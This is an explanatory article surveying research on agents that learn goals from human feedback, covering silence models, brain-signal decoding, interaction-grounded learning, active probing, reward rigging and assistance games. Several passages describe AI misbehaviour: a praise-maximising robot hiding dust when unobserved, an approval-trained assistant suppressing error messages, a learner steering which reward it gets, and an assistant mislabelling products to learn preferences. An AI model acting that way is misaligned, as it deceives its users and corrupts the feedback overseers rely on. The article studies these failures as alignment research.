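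A learner that understands one signal shouldn't assume that similar ones work the same way. Cederborg points out that a robot designed to maximise smiles minus frowns looks suspicious once we know how people use reward buttons, but that smiles, nods and frowns may not follow the same pattern. Researchers would have to study each separately.

### What silence means

In the worked example, the robot learned the most from an evening when the owner said nothing. Policy shaping would have learned nothing from that evening because it counts only labels, and a household robot will get no comment on much of what it does.

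Whether silence is good or bad news depends on the teacher. Cederborg and Oudeyer describe a model, based on studies of human teachers, that sums up a teacher in three numbers. The first, ε, is how often the teacher misjudges whether an action was correct. The second, μ<sub>+</sub>, is the probability that they praise an action they think correct. The third, μ<sub>−</sub>, is the probability that they scold one they think incorrect. From these we can work out how often the teacher stays silent:

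$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu_+) + \varepsilon(1-\mu_-),$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{incorrect}) = (1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu_-) + \varepsilon(1-\mu_+).$$

Anna praises 80% of the actions she thinks are correct, scolds 20% of those she thinks are incorrect, and misjudges one action in ten. She is therefore silent after 26% of correct actions and 74% of incorrect ones. If the robot initially gives its action a 50% chance of being correct, her silence should lower that to 26%. Boris misjudges actions as often as Anna, but he praises only 20% of those he thinks are correct and scolds 80% of those he thinks are incorrect, so his silence should raise the probability from 50% to 74%. If a teacher's rate of praise for actions they think are correct equals their rate of scolding for those they think are incorrect, silence doesn't change the probability.

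A robot can find out whether its teacher is like Anna or Boris by doing a task it already knows. Suppose it folds three shirts perfectly and hears nothing each time. If it began with even odds, it should now be about 96% sure that the teacher is like Boris. When it then tries something new and hears nothing, it can take the silence as mild approval, with a 72% chance that the action was correct. Without the shirt-folding evidence, the two possible meanings of silence would have cancelled out, leaving the robot with no information about the new action.

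The chatbot users described at the beginning, who either copy an answer or do nothing, fit the same model. They never scold, so μ<sub>−</sub> is zero. If they copy 5% of the answers they like, an uncopied answer lowers the probability that they liked it from 50% to only 49%.

Three fixed numbers can't capture what silence means in every case. If a teacher praises only beginners, silence suggests a mistake early in training but correct behavior later on. Silence may also just mean that the owner has left the room. The general form of Ω can account for both cases because its inputs include the history and the situation, but the learner then has to estimate more from the same amount of evidence.

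### Words and brain signals of unknown meaning

Cederborg, Oudeyer and their colleagues have tested joint inference in a series of experiments, each giving the learner less information than the one before. The first, *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2011), simulated a learner that had to find the task and the teacher's way of giving feedback at the same time. In the set-up, which Lopes describes in *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robot had to find out which object to pick up and where to take it. It could move in four directions, pick something up or release it, and after each action the teacher responded with one of 16 symbols. The robot knew eight of them at the start and had to learn the other eight. It also didn't know whether the teacher was judging its last action or telling it what to do next.

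Each guess about the task and the protocol implies something about what the unfamiliar words mean. In one example from Lopes's slides, the robot hears the unknown word "AgarraVer". Under one particular combination of task and protocol, the word can only be the name of a certain way of grasping. If the same word turns up later where that meaning makes no sense, that combination becomes less likely. The learner found the task despite noisy and ambiguous feedback, and Lopes concludes that it could learn some of the unknown symbols at the same time.

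Two years later, the robot no longer needed to know any words in advance. Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions*, had a robot identify which arrangement of cubes a person had in mind. The person could use any words, such as "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect, and the robot heard only the sounds. In simulations with recordings of real speech, it learned the meanings and the task together. A robot that already knew some of the instructions learned more efficiently when the teacher also used words it had never heard.

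This is possible because people are consistent. Someone who says "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect will keep doing so, and will keep wanting the same arrangement of cubes. For each goal on its list, the robot can work out which of its past moves would have been correct, and so which sounds would have to mean "correct". Under the true goal, the sounds labeled "correct" will resemble one another and differ from those labeled "incorrect", while under a false goal some "dog" sounds will be grouped with "cat" sounds.

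Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, turned this into a score that also works for signals as messy as brain activity. Let *e*<sub>i</sub> be the signal the machine received after its *i*th move, when it took action *a*<sub>i</sub> in state *s*<sub>i</sub>, and let *l* be a possible meaning, correct or incorrect. Leaving out a correction for how reliably the machine decodes signals, the score of a goal is

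$$\prod_i \sum_l p(e_i \mid l, \theta_{-i}) \; p(l \mid s_i, a_i, \text{goal}).$$

The last factor is the probability that the person meant *l*, if this was their goal. It allows for the person being wrong one time in ten. The term θ<sub>−i</sub> is a model of what "correct" and "incorrect" signals look like, fitted to every signal except the *i*th. The machine tests whether it could have predicted each signal from all the others. It chooses a goal when that goal scores nine times as high as every other goal.

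A small T-shaped world illustrates what can go wrong. A person wants the machine to go to the left end of the bar, and the machine knows only that the goal is at one end or the other. If it just moves back and forth along the bar, it gets one kind of signal for going left and another for going right. The signal for going left could mean "correct" if the goal is on the left, or "incorrect" if the goal is on the right, and both explanations fit the signals perfectly. A move up the stem towards the bar is correct whichever end is the goal, so the machine can learn from it what a "correct" signal looks like, but not where the goal is. The machine needs both kinds of move, and the next section explains how it can choose them.

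In simulations on a grid of 25 squares, any of which could be the goal, the machine's performance depended heavily on how distinct the two kinds of signal were. Grizou and colleagues measured this by how often an ordinary decoder, trained on labelled examples, would classify a signal correctly. Their machine reached over 30 goals in 500 moves on average when the decoder's accuracy was above 90%, but couldn't settle on even one when it was below 60%. It rarely settled on a wrong goal, with nine mistaken first goals in all the simulations with artificial signals.

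They then used recordings of electrical activity in people's brains. When someone sees a device make a mistake, their brain responds slightly differently than it does after a correct move. Teaching a machine to recognise the difference usually takes a calibration session of 30 to 40 minutes. With the clearest recordings, the machine reached about 20 goals in 500 moves without any calibration, and its first goal was always correct. Decoders that had learned from 200 to 400 labelled signals and then stopped learning got the first goal right only about three times in four.

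The method worked less well with live users. In *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015), eight people watched a cursor on the same kind of grid and mentally judged its moves. The cursor made 500 moves in about 50 minutes. It took 165 moves on average to reach the first target and about 60 to reach each later one. Later targets took fewer moves because, once the system had settled on a target, it could label all the earlier signals and use them to interpret new ones. On average, the cursor reached 6.9 correct targets and 1.5 wrong ones. The best session had 16 correct and 2 wrong, and the worst had 2 of each.

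Iturrate and colleagues also simulated how a calibrated system would have performed on the same recordings. On average, it would have reached only 4.0 correct targets, because calibration took about 200 of the 500 moves, but only 0.1 wrong ones. Around 18% of the targets the uncalibrated system reached were wrong, compared with 2 or 3% for the calibrated one. That trade-off may be acceptable in a game, but most people would probably put up with a calibration session for a wheelchair. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches, with a short calibration followed by continued self-correction.

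The researchers mention several possible reasons for the extra mistakes. One is that the system sometimes moved the cursor to learn about the signals rather than to approach the target, which may have confused the people watching it. The method also assumes that nobody changes their mind on the way to a target. And in some layouts, two goals fit the signals equally well if "correct" and "incorrect" swap meanings, a problem discussed in a later section. Here the researchers broke such ties using prior knowledge that the brain's response tends to be stronger to an error than to a correct move.

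### Learning from feedback without a list of goals

Inferring the cursor's target was possible because there were only 25 candidates. Nobody could list everything a user might want from a software assistant. *Interaction-grounded learning* doesn't need a list, but it makes a strong assumption about the feedback.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) defines the problem in rounds. In each round, the learner sees a context *x*, such as a user's request, and chooses one of *K* actions. The environment then produces a hidden reward *r*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and feedback *y*, which the learner sees. The feedback can be anything from a gesture to a recording. In one illustration, it is a picture of the reward as a number, which the learner can't yet read. The aim is to find a policy with a high success rate *V* using only the contexts, actions and feedback.

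The original version assumes that the feedback depends on the reward and nothing else. Once we know whether the action succeeded, the context and the action tell us nothing more about what the feedback will be. To see why this helps, suppose the user makes a certain gesture after 80% of successes and 30% of failures. Then

$$P(\text{gesture}) = 0.8\,V + 0.3\,(1 - V) = 0.3 + 0.5\,V.$$

The gesture becomes more common only if the learner succeeds more often. The learner doesn't know the 0.8 and the 0.3, but it can look for policies that change how often it sees the gesture. Any such change must come from a change in its success rate.

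The learner still has to find out whether the gesture signals success or failure. The independence assumption isn't enough to determine this, because it holds equally well if success and failure are swapped. The learner needs another fact, for instance that acting at random usually fails. Suppose there are ten actions and exactly one is right for each request. A learner that picks at random succeeds 10% of the time and sees the gesture in 35% of rounds. By choosing its actions to suit the requests, it can make the gesture appear in up to 80% of rounds, but it can't bring the rate below 30%. If the learner knows that random choices mostly fail, its success rate should have far more room to rise than to fall. The gesture's frequency has the same pattern, so the gesture must be a sign of success.

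A learner that tries to see the gesture as often as possible looks much like a praise maximiser. It differs only in assuming that feedback depends solely on success. Under that assumption, the robot can't earn the gesture by hiding a scorched shirt or spilling flour, because neither makes it more successful. The assumption fails if the owner smiles at any floor that looks clean, because the smile then depends on what the owner can see.

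*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes the condition by letting feedback depend on the action as well as the reward. For example, someone guiding a robot arm may wave to the left because it has gone too far to the right. Once the action and reward are known, feedback must still not depend on the context. The encouraging owner breaks this version too if the context includes the robot's sad appearance, because the owner then praises the same failure more on some days than on others.

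The owner who smiles at a spotless floor can satisfy the relaxed condition and still be no easier to learn from. Suppose sweeping dust under the rug is a success when guests are coming and a failure otherwise, and the owner smiles both times because the floor looks the same. Given the action, the smile doesn't depend on the context, as the condition requires. But it doesn't depend on the reward either, so however many evenings the robot sweeps dust under the rug, the smiles won't help it learn when it should have used the bin.

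## Acting so that the teacher's behaviour becomes informative

The robot can't learn from the owner's smiles whether hiding dust under the rug is acceptable, because the owner sees only a spotless floor. But it could sweep the dust under the rug while the owner is watching and see whether the owner still smiles. In the third of their simplified worlds, Cederborg and Oudeyer let the learner choose actions to see how the teacher responds. They judge the learner only on its final policy, so mistakes during learning don't count against it, though they would matter in a real flat.

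### Working out which action to try

An action is worth trying if the teacher's response is likely to improve the learner's policy. Let π be the policy the learner would otherwise adopt, π<sub>f</sub> the policy it would adopt after seeing signal *f*, and *V*<sub>u</sub> the expected score of a policy if *u* is the teacher's utility function. The expected usefulness of action *a* is then

$$\sum_{u,\Omega} P(u,\Omega) \sum_f P(f \mid u, \Omega, a)\,\big[V_u(\pi_f) - V_u(\pi)\big].$$

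An action's expected score is an average over the possible goals, signal models and responses. Suppose an owner who wants a clean flat gives binning the dust a score of 10 and hiding it under the rug −5. An owner who only wants the flat to look clean gives binning 2, because it takes longer, and hiding 8. If the two kinds of owner are equally likely, the robot should bin the dust, which has an expected score of 6, compared with 1.5 for hiding it.

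Now suppose the robot knows that this owner praises good results, and it tries the rug in full view. As before, silence would raise the probability of "clean" to 0.9, and the robot would keep binning, with an expected score of 9.2. Praise would lower the probability to 0.1, and the robot would switch to the rug, with an expected score of 6.7. The two responses are equally likely, so the average is 7.95, and the test raises the expected score by 1.95 points for every evening that follows.

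If the owner might instead be someone who always encourages, the same test has no value by itself, because the robot would learn more about its owner but bin the dust whatever the response. Silence would support that plan. Praise would lower the probability of "clean" to a third, at which point binning is still the better choice.

The robot can avoid this problem by first leaving the dust in the middle of the floor, which neither kind of owner wants. If the owner says nothing, the probability that they praise good results rises to 0.75. Praise for the rug would then be strong enough evidence to change the robot's policy. For this reason, Cederborg and Oudeyer expect that learning how a teacher gives feedback will usually be a good strategy, even though the learner is judged only on what the teacher wants.

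The machine in the T-shaped world can use the same reasoning to decide when to move up the stem. After some moves along the bar, its two remaining explanations predict the same signals for any further move along the bar but different signals for a move up the stem. One clear response to a move up the stem would therefore be enough to tell which explanation is right.

With two goals and two signal models, this calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic. When goals, signal models and responses vary continuously, the sums become a triple integral, which Cederborg and Oudeyer consider completely intractable even for a single action. The learner therefore needs a substitute, and each one has a weakness. It could try to learn as much as possible about *u*\*, but some differences between utility functions don't affect what it should do. It could instead seek out whatever surprises it most, but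 then it would watch television static indefinitely, because the next pattern of dots is unpredictable. The formula gives the static no value, because every hypothesis about the owner makes the same prediction about it.

### What the teacher can see

A response to the rug is informative only if the owner knows about the dust. Cederborg and Oudeyer therefore add a step to the signal model. The learner first estimates the teacher's *world model*, *w*, which is the teacher's best guess about the state of the world and what the learner has done. It then treats the signal as a response to that guess:

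$$w = V(z, s), \qquad f \sim \Omega(w, h, u).$$

Here *s* is the actual state of the world, and *z* is what the learner's sensors pick up about the teacher, such as a camera image showing which way the teacher is facing. *V* is the process that turns the world into the teacher's mental picture of it, and the learner has to estimate *V* too.

For an owner who is known to praise good results, the robot's options now look like this:

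| Action | Chance of praise if the owner wants it clean | Chance of praise if it need only look clean | Average chance of praise | Value of what the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug, owner out of the room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rug, owner watching | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.95 |
| Bin, owner watching | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the robot cleans while the owner is out of the room, both kinds of owner return to a floor that looks clean and respond in the same way. A robot that maximises praise would wait for the owner to leave and then use the rug, which earns as much praise as the bin for less work. A robot trying to learn its owner's goal would wait for the owner to come back before using the rug. Cederborg and Oudeyer compare this to a map-building robot that turns on the light before using its camera.

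The learner can also call the teacher over, or point out something it may have broken to see whether the teacher minds. To do this, the learner needs to know roughly what the teacher can see, which it can learn from experience. Suppose 90% of a teacher's verdicts are right and the other 10% are wrong because an object was hidden from the teacher. With enough verdicts, the learner can still work out the task. It can then identify the wrong verdicts and look for something in the camera images that predicts them.

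Cederborg and Oudeyer give an example inspired by Leo, a robot that Cynthia Breazeal and others used to study collaboration with people. A learner and a teacher sit on opposite sides of a table of coloured buttons, and neither can see all of them. If the teacher gives a bad score without having seen every relevant button, the learner might ignore the score, give it less weight, or apply it only to the buttons the teacher could see. If the teacher gives different scores to two actions that look identical to the learner, the teacher may be looking at a button the learner can't see.

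### Slowing down when unsure

A learner can also get better feedback by giving the teacher more time. Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, had 60 people train virtual dogs to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The people could only reward or punish the dog, and the dog treated their responses as evidence of which task they meant. One kind of dog slowed down when it was unsure what to do next. It measured its uncertainty by the *entropy* of its beliefs,

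$$H = -\sum_a P(a \text{ is best}) \ln P(a \text{ is best}),$$

which is zero when the dog is certain of the best action and highest when all the actions seem equally good. One of the rules the researchers considered lets the dog move at full speed only if *H* is at most 0.1. If it is choosing between two moves, it has to be about 98% sure of one of them.

The researchers wanted a dog that learned reliably in little time and few steps. When the dog hesitated where it was uncertain, people gave it more explicit feedback there, and it outperformed dogs that moved at a constant speed on several measures. The researchers also mention earlier work in which a learner could get more feedback by deliberately choosing bad actions. Hesitating seems better where it works, because it takes only a second or two, while a bad action can cause damage.

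### Testing another driver

A learner can't resolve some uncertainties just by watching, however long it waits. A car that wants to change lanes may not know whether the driver beside it is paying attention, and attentive and distracted drivers look much alike as long as both cars stay in their lanes. A human driver might edge over slightly to see how the other driver reacts. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) gave a simulated autonomous car a way to plan such tests.

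The car predicts how each type of driver would respond to a sequence of its own actions. The two types have different reward functions, with the distracted driver putting less weight on avoiding collisions. The car then looks for actions that maximise

$$\big[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big] + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}.$$

The first term is the drop in the entropy of its belief *b* about the driver. The second is its ordinary reward for driving well, including not crashing. λ sets the balance between the two, and the researchers chose its value by experiment.

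On a motorway, the car edged into the other driver's lane or braked in front of them, and at a junction it crept forward, though nobody had programmed it to make these moves. An attentive driver would react, while a distracted one would carry on. In the simulations, the car always formed a more accurate estimate of the driver's attentiveness than a car that only watched, which sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones or the reverse. The active car also did better in a study where real people drove in the simulator, some of them distracted by mobile phones.

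The car isn't trying to do what the other driver wants, but Sadigh and colleagues expect the method to work for inferring goals as well. A robot sharing control with a person could commit to one possible goal and see whether the person objected. They admit they don't know how willingly people would put up with this, and it isn't clear that motorway driving would improve if cars braked to check whether other drivers were alert.

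They also assume that the driver's style stays the same during the encounter, though a driver who has been cut off twice may become more aggressive. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports further simulations in which a car that probed did better than one that learned passively, and it too lists the fixed model of the human as an assumption that future work might relax. Teachers can also change, for instance by getting bored with a robot that repeats itself, so the value of a test should include its effect on the teacher's later behaviour.

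### When the learner can influence its own goal

A learner may also benefit from a change in its teacher. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider a learner that pursues its goal while learning what the goal is. Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor's yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask, and can get the higher reward by asking the mother.

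The paper calls a learning process *riggable* if the learner's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Suppose asking the mother takes an extra point off the child's reward. A child who wants the highest reward still asks her, because doing so gives a reward of 9 rather than 1. But the lost point would leave the child worse off as either a banker or a doctor, so the child has given up reward under both goals to end up with the easier one. The paper proves that every riggable process can lead to this kind of waste if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

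Preventing the average from moving isn't enough. For example, a chess player might toss a coin to decide which side to play and be rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the player can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. Each colour is still equally likely to earn the reward, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the player will make the switch.

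Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the right reward function, and the learner's actions can only help it discover those facts. If both parents are certain to agree, the child's process meets this condition, because it doesn't matter which of them the child asks.

They simulated the child as a robot on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step subtracted 0.1 points. When the robot knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them. Until it asked, its reward was an equal mix of the banker's and the doctor's, so it took the money and scored 4.9 points. Under the doctor's reward alone, it would have scored −0.1. When only the mother would say "banker", the robot went to ask her before collecting the money, although it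 already knew her answer.

The learner described in the previous section should be safe from this, provided its model of the teacher is right. It treats the goal as a fact about the teacher, and under Bayes' rule it can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. In the test with the rug, the probability of "clean" is equally likely to go to 0.9 or 0.1, which averages to the 0.5 it started at. If the robot already knows that its owner says "fine" to everything when late for work, it learns nothing from a "fine" at half past eight. The child goes wrong because it follows a fixed rule about whose answer counts, even though it knows what each parent will say.

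A robot with a poor model of its owner could still make the same mistake, for instance if its programmers told it to believe every "fine". Even a robot with a perfect model might persuade its owner that a flat only needs to look clean, and it would then be right about what the owner wants. Designers have to decide whether the owner's earlier or later wishes count.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest basing the learner's goal on what the teacher *would have said* if the learner had followed some harmless default policy. They compare this to telling a robot to pursue the goal that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the robot on. The robot can put its own message in the envelope, but that doesn't change what the person would have written. In the simulation, with "go and ask the mother" as the default, the robot stopped avoiding its parents and stopped asking questions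 whose answers it knew. This approach requires people to settle a good deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable.

### Hiding things for the teacher's benefit

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learner with no selfish motive may still reveal less to the teacher than it could. In the paper's model, a person and an assistant share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, and each may see things that the other can't. The assistant *interferes with observations* if it takes an action that leaves the person with less information than another, otherwise equivalent action would have.

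The best assistant often gives the user more information. Suppose an assistant installs software on a machine that doesn't record errors, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without an error record, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user is better off not running it and getting 0. If the assistant turns on error recording before installing the software, the user can run the experiment only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. An assistant trained on approval, by contrast, can have a reason to suppress the error messages.

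An assistant that knows more than the user may do better by hiding something. Say the user is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. If it can't send a message, it should remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal takes away information, but a user who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the shorter list than from the full one, because everything on it will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best strategy that doesn't interfere with what the user can learn, if we judge the assistant's whole policy and assume that the user understands it.

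People also make mistakes, and less information can sometimes help them make fewer. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A manual lists the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, leaving the user to judge it by its expected value of 4. Under the choice rule that Jeon and colleagues use, people often pick the wrong setting when the difference is only 1. With the reliability parameter β set to 1, the user gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The gain is tiny and depends on this particular model of human error.

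Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The person could see one, and the assistant could see the other for some products. The assistant could help only by hiding products. When it had no information of its own, every product it hid made the result worse. The best number of products to hide increased as the assistant knew more. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect making the choice for the person.

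In their remaining case, the assistant interferes to learn what the user wants. A user is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose a computer for the user, and it doesn't know whether they prefer ordinary processors or graphics chips. It can find out by making one of the two computers look as if it had graphics chips and seeing which one the user picks. This may be worthwhile if the user cares a lot about the type of chip and little about which of the two computers they get today.

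A user who knows the assistant's rule can make up for the shortened list but not for this interference, because they still can't tell what the computers really are. The paper avoids the word "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, if less certain, beliefs. Most users won't know the policy, and they would probably call a false label a deception. The assistant doesn't need the trick if it and the user can exchange messages freely, though Emmons and colleagues note that asking before every decision would be tiresome. The trick also works only on users who believe the labels. Once they find out, they may start choosing with the assistant in mind, which would make their choices harder to interpret than before.

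## Games in which only the human knows the reward

People who know that an assistant is learning from their choices may choose differently because of it. Someone who wants the assistant to get things right can pick whatever shows most clearly what they like, and an assistant that expects this can learn more from the choice. To work out what each should do, we have to treat the person as planning ahead rather than choosing by a fixed rule.

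*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a human and a robot as players in a game with a shared reward function that only the human knows. Later work calls this an *assistance game*.

### The rules

The players are a human, H, and a robot, R. The game has these parts:

- a set of states *S*, such as the possible conditions of a flat
- a set of actions for each player, *A*<sup>H</sup> and *A*<sup>R</sup>, which can differ, since the robot may be able to lift a sofa that the human can't
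- a transition rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>), the probability of each next state once both have acted
- a set Θ of possible values of the *reward parameter* θ, which describes what the human wants
- a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; θ), which both players share
- a distribution *P*<sub>0</sub> over starting states and values of θ
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

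In the flat, θ might be the number of points that a speck of dust under the rug costs. Chance draws a starting state and a value of θ from *P*<sub>0</sub>. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value was. At every step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The best pair of policies is the one that maximises

$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big].$$

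With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. Both players earn the same reward, but the robot can't see the running total, so its policy can depend only on the states and actions so far.

The robot's goal is always to maximise reward *for the human*, so sharing the human's reward doesn't give it the human's desires, such as the wish for coffee. Watching someone make coffee only changes the robot's beliefs about θ. If θ makes the human's coffee valuable, the robot earns reward when the human has some.

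The robot gains nothing from undeserved praise. If the owner says "good robot" while dust is hidden under the rug, the praise is an action by H, and the reward still depends on the dust. As the previous section explained, such a robot may still hide things if that helps the human. Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the reward function mentions neither.

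### What the robot has to remember

In an assistance game, the only private information is θ. The human has seen everything the robot has seen, so they can work out what the robot believes. This makes the best pair of policies easier to find than in a general cooperative game where the players see different things. There, each player has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs, and the computing time can grow doubly exponentially.

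The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "chop tomatoes if you want soup and cut bread if you want a sandwich". The coordinator doesn't know θ, but the human does and can follow the rule. The players can carry out any plan the coordinator could make, and the coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies they could follow, so the coordinator's best plan is also the best pair of policies.

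This turns a two-player game into a single-agent problem, a partially observable Markov decision process with |*S*| × |Θ| hidden states. An agent in such a process can act optimally using only its current beliefs. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot uses only the current state and its belief about θ, and the human uses both of those and θ itself. The robot doesn't need to remember the history behind its belief.

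The coordinator has many options to consider. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a cooking game in which each player can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two possible recipes, there are 4² = 16 rules assigning the human an action for each recipe and four actions for the robot, or 64 combinations at every step. With ten recipes, there would be over four million. The thesis shortens the search by using the fact that, for any plan the robot might follow, the human can calculate their own best action under each recipe. The algorithm fills in those actions and searches only over the robot's four.

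### Paperclips and staples

A two-step game shows why the human might give up some reward to teach the robot. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

A human who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item they preferred. A robot that expects this and sees two staples will conclude that θ is below 0.5. It does best by acting as though θ were the average of the values it still considers possible, here 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5, while 50 of each item are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that the human values the items equally, so it makes 50 of each.

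Now suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples very slightly better.

| The human makes | Human's part | The robot makes | Robot's part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 points, the human gains 4.1 for the pair. The two staples accurately showed what the human preferred, but not how weak the preference was.

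The human effectively chooses between 92 of the preferred item in total and 51 of each. Demonstrating one of each is better when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that knows this will still respond the same way, so neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Hadfield-Menell calls such a pair of policies a *pedagogic equilibrium*.

The general theorem concerns an expert demonstrator, who maximises the reward of the demonstration itself. Let π<sup>E</sup> be this expert's policy and br(π) the best response to a policy π. Then there are games in which

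$$\text{br}(\text{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E.$$

An expert demonstration may not be the best thing to show a robot, even one that responds perfectly to expert demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption that they are simply doing the task well.

The theorem establishes only that such games exist. In this one the benefit is small, because only people who are nearly indifferent act differently. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.3.

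The gain was much larger in a navigation experiment. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for half the available time, and the robot then had to start from a random square and collect reward by itself. The reward of a square depended on how close it was to several known points, with θ giving the weight of each point. The expert demonstrator headed for the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else. The teaching demonstrator chose a path τ to maximise

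$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

φ(τ) measures how much time the path spends near each point, and φ<sub>θ</sub> is what the robot would expect, on average, from someone with reward θ. The first term is the reward collected along the path. The second penalises a path that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets the balance between the two terms. When there were two areas of high reward, this demonstrator visited both.

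The researchers tested both demonstrators on 500 random values of θ and measured *regret*, the reward the robot lost because it had to infer θ. Hadfield-Menell reports that teaching reduced the average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with three points, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. The robot used the same standard inference method throughout. It learned best from the teaching demonstrator when it assumed a moderately noisy human. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour, and learned less well if it assumed perfect behaviour because too many values of θ led to the same ideal path. No people took part, so the experiment shows how much good teaching could help, but not whether people teach this way.

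### Learning from someone who is teaching

A robot can learn still more if it knows that the human is teaching. Shafto, Goodman and Frank explain this in *Learning from others* with a box that has two buttons and a light. Bob, who knows how the box works, presses both buttons and the light comes on. The light may need button A, button B or both together, and each possibility starts out equally likely.

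Suppose Bob presses buttons A and B, and a light comes on. The light might need only A, only B, or both, and we initially consider these three possibilities equally likely. If we ignore Bob's reasons, they remain equally likely. Now suppose Bob just wanted light and was equally likely to use any method that works. If A alone were enough, he could have pressed A or both, so he would have pressed both only half the time. The same goes for B. If the light needs both buttons, he had to press both. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of one half to "both" and a quarter to each of the others.

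Suppose instead that Bob caught your eye first and was showing you how the box works. If A were enough, a helpful teacher would have pressed only A, because pressing both would have been confusing. So you can be almost certain that the light needs both.

A learner can also infer something from what a teacher leaves out. If Tim pulls one knob on a complicated toy, gets a squeak and stops, he may just like squeaks, and the toy may do much more. But if he is teaching you about the toy, he has probably shown you everything it does.

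People do reason this way. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, describe earlier experiments in which people taught the boundary of a hidden rectangle by marking points as inside or outside it. The teachers placed the points near the corners. Two points just inside opposite corners are enough for a learner who knows the teacher is helping, but a learner who thinks the points are random might think the rectangle extends well beyond them. The teachers' choice of points helped learners, but they did worse when the experimenters said the points were random, even though the points were just as helpful.

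Ouyang and Frank tested whether an algorithm could benefit in the same way. They asked 40 people to teach rules about text, such as "exactly five digits", by giving examples. Many teachers gave pairs that differed only slightly, such as 12345, which fits the rule, and 1234A, which doesn't. Ouyang and Frank compared an ordinary Bayesian learner with one that estimated how likely a helpful teacher would be to choose these examples for each rule. At some settings, the second learner gave the right rule a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary learner. At worst, it did equally well. However, the learners had only three candidate rules to choose from in each case, and the model of teaching drew on examples that people had given.

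For demonstrations, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who picks a path *j* according to how strongly it would suggest the true reward function *R* to an observer:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}.$$

The observer is an ordinary inverse reinforcement learner who thinks the teacher is just doing the task. The exponent α measures how carefully the teacher chooses a path. At α = 0 the teacher picks one at random, and at very high values the teacher always picks the clearest one available. A cook who follows this model might wash their hands thoroughly after touching raw chicken so that a beginner notices that washing matters.

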